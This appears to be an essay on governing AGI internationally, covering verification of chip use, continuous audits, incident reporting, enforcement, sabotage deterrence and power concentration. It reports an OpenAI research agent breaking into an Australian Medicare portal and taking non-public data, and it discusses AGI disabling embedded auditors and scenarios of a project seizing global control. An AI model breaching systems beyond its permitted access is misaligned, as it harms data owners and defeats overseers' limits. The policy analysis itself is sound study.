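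OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. That disadvantage is also a reason not to rely on voluntary standards.

### Mixed boards with AI assistants

A multi-stakeholder body would give companies, academics and campaigning groups seats alongside governments. In The Millennium Project's version, called a "TransInstitution", the body works with a set of narrow AI tools. One might track computing power and another read system logs, and each would report continually to the people on the board and to national agencies. The appeal of this model is that it would combine expertise with constant monitoring, but even a sympathetic participant wondered who could supervise millions of AGI activities.

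Suppose a licensed AGI performs a million tasks a day, and the tool wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. People then have about 1,000 false alarms to check every day. At 20 minutes each, that takes 333 hours, or a full working day for 42 reviewers. For 500 such systems, the body would need 21,000 reviewers. If it checked only a sample of the flagged tasks, it would miss some real violations.

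Another participant doubted that a narrow tool could detect a breach of an ethical principle, though it might handle a well-defined indicator. It seems right, for example, to use a tool to detect that a system has used twice its permitted computing power, and to have people decide whether its advice to a patient was manipulative.

Companies with votes could also weaken the rules they have to follow. One participant's design avoids this by reserving the governing board for governments and limiting researchers and industry to separate advisory councils.

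### What the survey ratings show

The Millennium Project asked how effective each of five models would be. The shares below come from its counts of individual answers. They differ from the 51% and 47% it reports for the first and second models, apparently because it added rounded percentages.

| Model | "High" or "very high" | "Low" or "very low" |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-stakeholder body with narrow AI tools | 90 of 179 (50.3%) | 35 (20%) |
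| UN AGI agency with help from other agencies | 85 of 184 (46.2%) | 45 (24%) |
| Decentralised AGI that nobody owns | 84 of 187 (44.9%) | 46 (25%) |
| Chips pooled in supervised centres | 75 of 180 (41.7%) | 64 (36%) |
| UN agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 78 of 190 (41.1%) | 49 (26%) |

If one supporter of the top model had answered "50/50", its share would have fallen to 89 of 179, or 49.7%, which is short of a majority. The usual 95% margin for sampling error is 1.96 × √(0.503 × 0.497 ÷ 179), or about 7 percentage points either way. The top model's range is 43% to 58% and the bottom model's is 34% to 48%, so they overlap. The gap between the two is 9 points, and the margin for a gap between two separate groups of this size would be about 10. Many of the same people rated both models, so calculating an exact margin would require their individual answers.

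Even this calculation is generous, because it assumes that people recruited through the project's own network are a random sample. There is no clear winner in the ranking.

The low ratings are slightly more informative. Pooled chips received 36% low ratings, compared with 20% for the multi-stakeholder body, a gap that sampling error would not easily explain. These participants probably disliked pooling more, though the rest of the world may not.

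The questions also had problems. People rated each model separately, so someone could call all five highly effective. The first model combined a type of board with a type of software, so a high rating could reflect approval of either. In several comments on decentralised AGI, people said it would happen anyway, which suggests that some were rating how likely it was. Nobody rated a nuclear-style inspectorate, the certification of jurisdictions, a joint laboratory, open investment or self-regulation.

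### Matching institutions to jobs

The ratings in this table are judgments based on the arguments above. "Capture" means that the supervised companies or states come to control the supervisor.

| Option | Speed | Reach | Resistance to capture | Dependence on great-power consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN agency that certifies national licensing | Slow | Potentially every state | Medium: many members, but a few pay most of the costs | High |
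| Nuclear-style inspectorate | Slow to set up | Large sites in member states | Fairly good with its own staff and budget | Very high |
| Certification of jurisdictions | Medium: a few big markets could start | Members and countries that trade with them | Medium: weak against a very large state | High |
| Joint laboratory | Slow | Its own work, unless a treaty bans rivals | Weak against its main funders | Very high if it is to be the only one |
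| Pooled chips | Slow | All large training, if members surrender their chips | Depends on who runs the centres | Very high |
| Multi-stakeholder body with AI tools | Medium | Whoever takes part | Weak if companies vote | Medium |
| Decentralised development | Already under way | Anyone, but with no control over them | Strong at first, weaker if one party has most of the chips | Low |
| Open global investment | Fast | Investors worldwide, under the host's rules | Weak if founders keep most of the votes | High for the host, low for others |
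| Self-regulation with outside auditors | Fastest | Companies that sign | Weak | Low |

Institutions that can be set up quickly tend to be weak, and those that could stop a determined developer mostly need the consent of the United States and China. A drafter can partly avoid this trade-off by giving different jobs to different bodies. An ICAO-style organisation could start now on test methods and incident reports, since states agreed on technical matters in 1944 while they still disagreed about the aviation market. Licensing could stay with national regulators and come under international certification later. A fund and regional chip pools could distribute some of the benefits.

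The kind of inspection needed depends on what researchers find out about alignment. If developers can prove that their systems are safe, certified national regulators may be enough, with international audits to check the regulators' work. If they can't, the agreement needs a nuclear-style inspectorate for large training runs, and the two leading states have to let its inspectors in. Because the inspectorate would take years to set up, the states would have to begin negotiating before they know whether they need it.

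In the meantime, governments could strengthen the White House accord without a treaty by changing who hires the auditors. The companies could pay into a common fund, and an independent office could assign each company an auditor and set a minimum list of tests. A developer could then no longer replace an auditor for writing an unfavorable report.

A failing institution may look busy for years. A certifier may approve every country that applies, or inspectors may go only where their hosts invite them. Incident reports may fall while AI use grows, which more likely means that companies have stopped reporting than that the systems have become safer. Auditors may also leave for jobs at the companies they audited. The office that runs the agreement should publish yearly figures on certification refusals, unannounced visits, incident reports and auditors' job moves, so that outsiders can notice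 the pattern even if the office's managers would rather ignore it.

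## Checking compliance and acting on violations

An inspectorate is useful only if it can find out what developers do with their chips and someone acts on its findings. Verification means checking that the other parties comply, which is narrower than judging whether AI is safe. Inspectors might confirm that a company stayed below 10^25 FLOP and ran every agreed test, but its model could still be dangerous if the parties had chosen the wrong tests.

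In his 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed an early plan for checking compliance. AI chips would occasionally save a copy of the model they were training. Inspectors would compare these copies with the developer's record of the training run, and would track chip sales to prevent secret stockpiling.

Two reports from July 2025 cover such methods in much more detail. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six "layers" of checks, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines which kinds of agreement states could verify. Both reach cautiously optimistic conclusions, but they are not fully independent because Miles Brundage co-wrote both.

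According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors have to confirm four claims:

1. Developers used their declared chips in the way they reported.
2. That use followed the rules.
3. The declared chips did no other large-scale work.
4. Nobody has a large stock of undeclared chips.

A violator will look for the weakest check. If inspectors have a 95% chance of spotting a false training record but only a 40% chance of finding a hidden data centre, a well-informed violator will build the data centre, so better checks on training records will not help. A violator could also split a breach between declared and hidden chips so that each part stays below the limit. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each check at about half of the overall limit.

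### Declaring chips and confirming the count

Owners of large computing clusters first declare what they have and where it is. Inspectors can check these declarations against the supply chain. Because few companies make advanced chips, an inspectorate could record each chip at the factory and track it through sale, resale and destruction. Inspectors could then visit a random sample of chips to check that they are at their recorded locations.

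Chips that companies sold before the register began are harder to trace. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia alone shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023. If inspectors account for 97% of 10 million chips, the missing 300,000 may be broken, recorded incorrectly, or running in a secret data centre.

On-site inspections would borrow much from nuclear safeguards. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines these safeguards one mechanism at a time. Nuclear inspectors visit a plant during construction to check for hidden rooms or pipes, and they leave cameras that show whether anyone has tampered with them. Both methods would work in a data centre today if the owner let the inspectors in.

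### Checking what the chips do

A correct count of chips doesn't show what they are used for. A company could declare that its 20,000 chips are for weather forecasting but use them to train a forbidden model.

Inspectors could check a declared training run by picking random segments, rerunning them on chips they trust, and seeing whether the results roughly match the developer's record. This takes far less computing than repeating the whole run. But honest results can differ slightly, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order. A dishonest developer may also be able to fake a record that passes.

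Two of the six layers use separate devices to monitor the chips from outside. Sensors can measure electricity use or temperature and show whether the chips did more computing than the declared task required. If the measurements are accurate only to within 5%, the operator of a site with 100,000 chips can hide the work of 5,000. Network taps record a sample of the data that chips exchange. They reveal more, but the most thorough taps would require manufacturers to redesign equipment close to the chips.

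Another layer uses security features inside the chips. With "secure boot", a chip starts only with approved software, which could keep a signed record of the chip's work. "Confidential computing" lets a chip process data while hiding it even from whoever operates the machine. These features could in principle give the clearest view of what a chip has done, but they have security flaws. A graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's security modules in 2020, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's related technologies in 2024. Owners often can't repair a flaw in finished hardware, and replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

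Harack and colleagues think the confidential-computing features of chips already on sale could let verification start quickly on an important share of the world's AI chips. Baker and colleagues expect determined attackers to get around these features. Both could be right, because a feature that stops a company from cheating may not stop a foreign intelligence service that has the chip in its own building.

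Harack and colleagues also think developers might design, build and install off-chip devices in as little as several months. That seems optimistic, because two rival states would have to take the devices apart and approve them before either allowed them into a data centre, and full coverage could require millions of them.

The remaining three layers rely on people. Whistleblowers report violations on purpose, employees may reveal them by accident in interviews, and intelligence agencies look for them without the other state's cooperation. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. A whistleblower programme works better if every employee regularly meets inspectors in person, because the employer then can't tell from the meetings who reported a violation.

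Large projects are hard to keep secret. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors, and Google's Gemini paper lists 1,254. If 300 people know about a breach and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a year, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. With 30 people it falls to 26%. A violator would therefore keep the team small, which becomes easier as AI takes over more of the engineering.

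### How many chips to check

The same arithmetic applies to inspecting chips. Suppose a country has declared a million chips and misuses 1% of them. If inspectors examine 300 at random and always recognise misuse, they have about a 95% chance of finding a case. If the country misuses only 0.1%, they need to examine about 3,000 for the same chance. The sample sizes would be almost the same for a country with 10 million chips, so inspectors don't need to examine more chips as the industry grows, as long as they are trying to detect misuse of a fixed percentage of them.

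If inspectors recognise misuse only half of the time, they need about 600 checks to find a violator that misuses 1% of its chips. If the host has an hour's warning and can stop the forbidden work, inspectors may find nothing however many chips they examine. The chips, or devices attached to them, therefore have to keep a record that the host cannot erase.

Smaller breaches are harder to find, but they take longer. In the example, 0.1% of the stock is 1,000 chips, which would need more than nine months to perform 10^25 operations at 40% use. An inspection of 300 random chips would find at least one of them only 26% of the time, but nine monthly inspections would do so about 93% of the time. A violator who used 10,000 chips would finish in a tenth of the time but have only a 5% chance of getting past a single inspection.

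### Searching for undeclared sites

Sampling chips from the register can't find unregistered ones. To look for hidden sites, inspectors can use satellite images, including infrared images that show heat, electricity records, and the sales records of companies that make cooling and power equipment. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them can draw up to 7 megawatts before cooling. A factory can use that much too, so high electricity use would justify a visit but wouldn't prove that a site has hidden chips.

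Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and similar sources as supplements, because a state could put a data centre underground, underwater or inside an ordinary-looking factory. It could also spread the work over many small sites. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that spreading the work would reduce developers' efficiency only slightly. If so, inspectors would have to monitor small data centres as well as large ones. But hiding a site requires builders, suppliers and technicians, any of whom might reveal it.

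Inspectors also have to find the site within the breakout time, which is the time a violator needs from starting a breach to finishing a prohibited system. Suppose a hidden site has 10,000 H100-class chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and runs them at 40% of that speed. It performs 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 operations a second and reaches 10^25 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A violator that starts just after a monthly search would finish about a day before the next one. In one calculation, Baker and colleagues assume nearly twice that speed for an H100, which would shorten the run to about 15 days.

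Finding a breach, confirming it, deciding on a response and stopping the run must together take less than the breakout time. Weekly searches, a week to confirm and a week to decide could use 21 of the 29 days, leaving eight to stop the run. With 100,000 chips the whole run takes three days, which is too short for any schedule of visits, so sites of that size need monitoring around the clock.

### Protecting secrets

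Inspectors need access to the model, the data and the code to check a training run, and these are what the developer most wants to hide. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes that a scheme suitable for road-traffic statistics might be impractical for state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula.

Harack and colleagues propose a solution that uses a digital fingerprint, a short code that a computer calculates from a file:

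1. While a model is training, trusted hardware calculates fingerprints of the files involved and gives only these to the inspectors.
2. The developer later takes the encrypted files to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together.
3. Computers there recalculate the fingerprints. If the developer has changed a file, its fingerprint no longer matches.
4. The computers run the inspectors' secret tests on the files and release only the result, perhaps just "pass" or "fail".

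Neither side sees the other's secrets, but both have to trust the hardware. The fingerprint proves only that a file hasn't changed. If the developer could choose which files to fingerprint, it could submit a harmless model and withhold the real one. The training hardware, or the network it uses, therefore has to produce the fingerprints.

The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined. That is encouraging, but the participants wanted the pilot to succeed, and a treaty has to work even when a party is trying to cheat.

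The table shows how ready the main methods were in mid-2025. The ratings summarise the two reports, with some simplification.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain records and inspections | Where chips are and who owns them | Usable for new chips, harder for old ones |
| Satellite images and electricity data | Sites that deserve a visit | Usable now, but a careful state can evade them |
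| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Any kind of breach, if somebody talks | Usable now, with unknown reliability |
| National intelligence | Any kind of breach | Usable now, but hard for other states to confirm |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Whether a declaration is accurate | Needs research on faked records |
| Power sensors and network taps | Undeclared work on declared chips | Needs research, manufacture and installation |
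| On-chip records | Exactly what each chip did | Needs much stronger security |
| Chips that refuse forbidden work | Little, but they prevent the breach | Needs research, and risks giving somebody a switch over other people's computers |

Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Even then, they consider detailed rules for AI weapons much harder to verify. A treaty signed in 2026 would therefore have to rely at first on chip counts, inspections and whistleblowers.

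Combining methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. If alignment is unsolved, inspectors may need to catch about 99% of attempts, as in the opening example. If each method catches 60% of breaches, reaching that level takes five fully independent methods, since 0.4^5 is about 1%. By mid-2025 only the three methods that rely on people were close to ready, and a state that is good at keeping secrets could defeat all three at once.

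### Continuous audits

Inspectors can count chips every month, but an AGI that learns or rewrites itself may behave differently the day after an audit. Continuous auditing monitors a system while it runs and raises an alarm when it breaks a rule. Developers could log everything the system does, like an aircraft's flight recorder, or send live data to an outside monitor. They could also build the auditing software into the AGI.

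In The Millennium Project's survey, only 29% of participants gave 9 or 10 out of 10 to this last option, which would connect every AGI to national regulators through embedded software. This was the lowest share for any of the seven design concepts in that question. An independent body that continually monitors compliance did somewhat better, at 38%. The project doesn't explain the low rating, but participants gave some reasons in their comments. One thought the software should be voluntary, because people who ignore the law would also ignore or bypass the software. Another thought real-time monitoring would be very difficult in democracies. A third wanted a careful review of the embedded software. However, one participant called all seven concepts necessary.

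The 29% excludes people who rated the idea 8 out of 10, so the other 71% did not necessarily oppose it. Still, the doubts seem justified. An AGI that can edit its own code could also edit an auditor inside that code. The project also suggested that the UN could update such software continually, as companies update anti-virus programs. A hacker who forged one update could then reach every certified AGI in the world. Putting the monitor on separate hardware that the AGI cannot change avoids the first problem, and using several different monitors reduces the second.

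Proposals also differ on what to audit. In The Millennium Project's earlier study, Francesca Rossi of IBM wanted auditors to concentrate on how people use AI systems, because limits on research could hold back work on alignment. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) instead recommends auditing models, information security and company governance for development above a compute threshold. Auditing frontier developers this broadly is safer, because a system can do harm before it has any users.

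### What the Medicare breach shows about reporting deadlines

Monitoring won't catch everything, so governments also need developers to report what goes wrong. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from documents released in parliament:

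| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves public and non-public data |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address for cybersecurity tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, notice the email almost 36 hours later |
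| About 19 September | The news reaches the Prime Minister's office, nine days after the email |

The harm was small, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. But Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, announcing the breach in September, acknowledged that the government's own systems had missed it. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's email.

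Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He told the inquiry that the company had learned it is better to inform people even with partial information (also quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026)). If the law had required a first notice within 72 hours, OpenAI would have had to tell the Australian government by 15 August, at least 26 days earlier than it did, and could have sent a fuller report later.

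OpenAI took eight weeks to notice this breach, and a deadline that starts when the company discovers a breach would not have shortened that time. Such a deadline could even reward a company for not looking. The rules therefore also need to require developers to search their records, which can be expensive. In October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents.

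Governments must also be ready to receive the reports. Between July 2019 and June 2025, Services Australia processed only 27% of its confirmed data breaches within the required time, according to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*. An agreement should give developers one staffed contact point in each country. The channel between Washington and Beijing for AI incidents also needs one on each side.

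The definition of an incident may matter more than the deadline. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems will have between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Draft Guidance Issued On Serious Incident Reporting* (2025). These include deaths, serious damage to property and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An agent that broke into a government website and read some file names would probably not qualify, although governments want early warnings of exactly this kind.

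On 10 November Australia announced that it would require AI companies to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, with a bill planned for 2027 (CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). Until then, reporting to the government remains voluntary. The plan calls for "rapid" notification but does not yet set a deadline, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The government is also considering criminal penalties for serious misconduct. If an honest report could lead to prosecution, a company's lawyers would have a reason to describe incidents as narrowly as possible. A government review recommended exploring protections for those who report. A treaty should include such protections and punish concealment severely.

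### False accusations

Inspectors can accuse an innocent state as well as miss a guilty one. Suppose they check 500 data centres, two of which are breaking the rules. Their test catches 95% of violators and wrongly flags 2% of the others. On average, it will flag 1.9 guilty sites and about 10 innocent ones, so only about 16% of the flagged sites are guilty. If a second, independent test with the same error rates also flags a site, the chance of guilt rises to about 90%. The second test adds much less if the same harmless feature, such as an unusual cooling system, can trigger both.

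Iraq shows that inspectors can miss a real violation and that governments can act on a mistaken suspicion. Before 1991, nuclear inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. In 2003, the United States and Britain invaded over weapons that Iraq no longer had, although inspectors working there had asked for more time.

An agreement can make accusations less dangerous by requiring stronger evidence for harsher responses. It should also discourage states from using accusations to see inside a rival's laboratories. The accused state could choose to have inspectors from neutral countries, and the accuser could pay for any inspection that finds no violation.

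Officials can also rule out a violation too soon. When Australia announced the Medicare breach, its deputy prime minister said the agent's contacts with three other websites appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. One of those sites belonged to the health agency whose non-public data the agent had tried to get. OpenAI has since confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, some of it non-public. It would have been safer to say that no violation had been found so far.

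### From a query to the use of force

Baker and colleagues list increasingly burdensome responses to ambiguous evidence, from a request for clarification to a temporary shutdown. The table adds penalties for a confirmed breach. The evidence and decision-makers it lists are suggestions.

| Response | Evidence required | Who could order it | Effect on a breach in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | An anomaly | Inspectors | None, though it warns the violator |
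| Intensive inspection | No satisfactory answer | Inspectors | May expose it within days |
| Temporary shutdown of suspect chips | Two independent signs of a serious breach | Head of the inspectorate, with a quick review by member states | Immediate, if the operator obeys |
| Suspension of access to shared models and rented chips | A confirmed breach, or refusal to admit inspectors | Council of members, without the accused | Fast for rented chips, none for the violator's own |
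| Chip embargo | A confirmed serious breach | States that make chips and chip-making machines | Little for months or years |
| Trade and financial sanctions | A breach that continues | Member governments or the UN Security Council | Slow |
| Sabotage or force | Strong evidence of an imminent catastrophe | The Security Council, or states acting alone | Fast, with a risk of war |

Most of these responses are too slow to stop a 29-day training run. An embargo keeps a country from buying new chips, but the country can still use the chips it already has. Slow penalties are useful mainly as deterrents, and the more breaches inspectors miss, the larger the threatened penalties have to be.

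The inspectorate also has to work out whom to punish. A company may have broken the rules on its own, or its government may have told it to. Baker and colleagues suggest using reporting duties to tell these cases apart. A government that promptly reports a violation by its own company is probably not involved, while one that fails to report a large training run on its territory may be. The company can face fines, the loss of its licence or prosecution at home, while penalties against the country apply only if its government took part in the violation or knowingly ignored it.

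#### Who decides

The International Atomic Energy Agency refers serious cases to the Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a resolution. If an AGI agreement did the same, the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, could each block punishment of itself or any state it chose to protect. A veto can also stop monitoring, as Russia's did in March 2024 when it ended the work of the UN panel that monitored sanctions against North Korea.

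One way around a veto is to make action automatic unless members vote to stop it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand an inspection of another member's site, and it goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. No state has ever used this procedure, perhaps because a public accusation has such serious diplomatic consequences. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran allowed a participant to bring back UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not block them. Britain, France and Germany used that clause in 2025, but Russia and China rejected the result, which shows that automatic decisions still depend on states to carry them out.

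An embargo may depend less on the UN than on the few countries that supply chips and chipmaking machines. Those countries could agree in advance to stop deliveries if the inspectorate finds a violation. This would work better against a middle-sized state than against the United States, whose companies design many of the chips, or against China, if it makes its own.

Two experts in The Millennium Project's first study considered the most extreme forms of enforcement. The retired OECD expert thought it would be legitimate to invade a country and replace its leaders if that was necessary to stop it from building a "doomsday device". Ben Goertzel thought that controlling AGI worldwide would require a global police state, so he opposed trying. Neither explained how anyone could invade a nuclear power, and the two leading AI states both have nuclear weapons.

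#### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state that sees a rival bidding for AI dominance can sabotage the project, first by hacking and if necessary by bombing data centres. In their view, neither side has much to gain by seeking dominance, since each knows the other could do this. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

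The threat of sabotage can deter a state from racing even if sabotage would often fail. In the earlier two-state example at a risk of 0.1, racing alone is worth 7 and mutual restraint is worth 5. If successful sabotage would reduce the racer's payoff to 0, restraint is the better choice when the chance of success is above 2/7, or about 29%.

The state making the threat must also be willing to carry it out. In the same example, a state that lets its rival race alone expects a payoff of −2. Suppose that sabotage restores mutual restraint, worth 5, unless it starts a war, worth −20 to the saboteur. Sabotage is then the better choice if the chance of war is below 28%. At a risk of 0.3, where doing nothing is worth −6, the limit rises to 44%. Greater fear of AI makes the threat more credible, but it also makes governments more willing to risk a war.

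The most important objection, made in Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), is that states can't easily see how close a rival is to superintelligence. They might miss an advance in algorithms that needs no new construction, or attack a large but harmless training run. They can also mistake an accident, such as an escaped AI agent, for sabotage. Destroying a data centre does not destroy copies of the model stored elsewhere, so an attack may delay a rival by only a few months.

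Deterrence by threat of sabotage needs good verification almost as much as a treaty does. The threat may give states a reason to accept inspectors, since rivals have less reason to attack a training run that a government can prove is harmless. If states relied on the threat instead of inspectors, they would leave decisions about war to intelligence agencies working from incomplete evidence.

### Criminals, terrorists and openly released models

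Criminals and terrorists don't sign treaties, and sanctions against their home countries may not affect them. Few could train a frontier model themselves. At the 2025 price, the 10,000 chips in the breakout example would cost about $310 million, and the buyer would attract attention. It is cheaper to steal a model, rent access under a false name or download a publicly released one.

Each of these routes needs a different defence. Developers can make theft harder by limiting who can copy a model and how fast data can leave their systems. Cloud companies can check who their customers are, as the new US chip rule already requires for some of them. Irakli Beridze of the UN's crime research institute told The Millennium Project that his organisation and Interpol train police to recognise and counter criminal uses of AI. Dale Moore, an adviser to the US Defense Department, thought only good AI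 systems could stop bad ones, though he expected attackers to learn how the defences work and adapt.

An openly released model is the hardest to control because nobody can recall it. Users can remove its safeguards and run it on a few machines, while Baker and colleagues' methods are meant to oversee thousands of chips. An anonymous contributor from the Russian Academy of Sciences warned in the 2023 study that open models and many small participants sharing computing power could make AGI rules hard to enforce. Goertzel favours open development anyway, arguing that criminals also use the internet and Linux but that good users outnumber them. His argument holds when defenders can repair the damage, but a single group with a pathogen could do irreversible harm even if almost all other users meant well.

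Before releasing an open model, developers should have to test it with its safeguards removed, since some users will remove them. Regulators should be able to delay its release if it would give substantial help with a biological weapon. Models below that level can stay open, so researchers and small companies keep the benefits.

The retired OECD expert was most worried about doomsday cults that want humanity to end, because no penalty would deter them. He suggested a social norm strong enough that neighbours and colleagues would report anyone trying to build a superintelligence. That might help against a group that needs engineers and a warehouse, but it would help less as the necessary equipment shrinks. A group with 100 chips at 40% use would need almost eight years to perform 10^25 operations. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after five years the same chips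 could train an equally capable model in about 12 days.

Baker and colleagues accept that inspectors probably cannot prevent this kind of spread indefinitely. They see verification as a way to control the newest capabilities while governments prepare for many people to have them.

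## Preventing the concentration of power and choosing whose values count

An inspectorate that can find every large data centre and shut it down within hours could stop a dangerous AGI project. Whoever controls the inspectorate could also use those powers against a commercial rival, a disobedient country or a political opponent. A weaker inspectorate is harder to abuse, but it leaves power with whichever company or government builds AGI first. Every design involves this trade-off, but some require much less power than others to provide the same protection.

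### What the experts of 2023 feared

In The Millennium Project's first study, an anonymous contributor from the Russian Academy of Sciences warned that someone could easily and invisibly design global rules to preserve the current leader's advantage. For example, a ban on new training above 10^25 FLOP would treat every country alike on paper, but a country that already had ten models above that limit could keep using them, while a country with none could never catch up.

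Ben Goertzel expected large companies to capture any heavy regulation and use it to shut out everyone else. The White House accord of September 2026 gives this fear some support. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, points out that the accord names no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos worried instead that policymakers would listen to industries that feel threatened by AI and ignore the people who make it.

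Goertzel also feared surveillance. He had worked for years on AI tools for military intelligence and recalled agencies collecting far more data than they could analyse. AI now lets them analyse it, and he expected the agencies to ignore any rules governments adopted.

The retired OECD expert thought the greatest risk in governing AGI was that someone might seize or abuse a powerful global regime. He still considered a global surveillance dictatorship "arguably preferable to extinction", and wanted checks and balances to avoid both. His comparison is reasonable, but it justifies a strict regime only if that regime lowers the risk of extinction and no milder design would lower it as much.

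Suppose that a good future is worth 1, a lasting dictatorship 0.2 and extinction 0. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Arrangement | Chance of extinction | Chance of dictatorship if humanity survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 20% | 0% | 0.80 |
| Strict regime that works | 5% | 10% | 0.87 |
| Strict regime that inspectors can't enforce well | 15% | 10% | 0.78 |
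| Milder regime | 8% | 2% | 0.91 |

The strict regime is better than no regime if it works, but worse if it mostly fails. The milder regime is the best of the four options, even though it leaves a higher risk of extinction than the strict regime. Someone who thought a permanent dictatorship was as bad as extinction would favor the milder regime even more.

The top row overstates the value of having no agreement, because AGI could produce a dictatorship without any treaty. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous author nonplus (2026) estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve alignment. If that figure replaced the zero in the table, having no agreement would be worth only about 0.65, and even the badly enforced regime would be an improvement. Nonplus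 acknowledges that the estimate rests largely on gut feeling. Still, anyone who objects that a treaty could lead to tyranny should compare that risk with the risk of tyranny without one.

### How the first AGI project could end up governing the world

The research organisation Forethought makes the most direct argument that AGI could concentrate power by default. The argument in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) runs as follows:

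1. Some project builds AGI and knows how to align it.
2. The project has to decide what the AGI should obey. The obvious choice gives its governing board the last word, including over any change to the AGI's written principles.
3. The AGI speeds up AI research so much that it soon leads to superintelligence.
4. The project can then automate nearly the whole economy, raise its own army quickly, disarm other militaries and stop anyone else from building superintelligence.
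5. The board now decides what happens to the world. It may hand power back, but nobody can make it do so.

The argument depends on several assumptions. If alignment fails, the board controls nothing. Competitors catch up if progress is slow, and suppliers can bargain with the project if it needs chips or machines from abroad. Other governments might also intervene during the third step, before the project becomes too strong. Forethought presents the note as work in progress and claims only that the possibility deserves serious attention.

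Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other. A three-month lead gives a company little power at today's pace. If AI made research ten times faster, that lead would equal two and a half years of today's progress, and the leader's advantage would be much harder to overcome.

#### Whether a government or a company should lead

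If the first AGI project might govern the world, Forethought would rather have governments lead it. Companies designed their boards to run businesses, and a chief executive could outwit the board or ignore it once the AGI obeyed him. Even if the board kept control, political power would belong to the largest shareholders. Forethought also expects a government to take over a successful private project anyway, probably in haste and without foreign partners.

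However, Forethought considers a private company the least likely developer to reach such a position, because its own government can monitor and seize it. Nonplus agrees, attributing only about 8 of the 23 percentage points to routes that involve just a company leader. Most of the risk involves a head of government, either an autocrat whose country overtakes the democracies in AI or an elected leader who teams up with an AI company. Putting the government in charge of the project therefore removes the outsider best placed to stop it.

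Bostrom raises a related doubt about democratic oversight of a state project. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and Harry Truman, the vice president, learned of it only after Roosevelt died. A government AGI project run under similar secrecy would get very little supervision from parliament. Cotra's essay weakens the case for private leadership too, because it anticipates militaries that depend wholly on AI for defence. A government whose army ran on one company's AI might find it hard to seize that company.

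Forethought proposes an AGI project led by several democracies, so that the others can resist if one government turns authoritarian. This reduces the risk of a dictator but makes a world government more likely, since a coalition would have more military power than a single country and could control the whole chip supply chain.

Forethought would leave most countries out of the coalition. It argues that going from one ruler to 100 million represented people is a 100-million-fold increase, while going from several hundred million to 8 billion is only about a ten- or twentyfold increase. It also cites a survey in which 64% of people across 24 countries approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. The arithmetic is correct but does little to show that the exclusion is fair. If the 7 billion people outside the coalition have different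 interests from those inside it, representing more people who share the insiders' interests does not help the outsiders.

In *How to stop the AI apocalypse*, the economist Kaushik Basu suggests that monopoly is the real problem. He notes that atomic bombs were used in war only when one country had them, and that countries held back once others had them too. A single case is weak evidence, and AGI differs from the bomb because each additional project adds another chance of losing control. Still, his example supports giving several parties the means to stop a shared project.

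### Limiting what the regime can do

The retired OECD expert proposed the simplest safeguard, a mandate limited to what is needed to manage existential risk. States would leave every other dispute about AI out of the agreement. The body could inspect a training run, for example, but couldn't regulate political speech or job losses.

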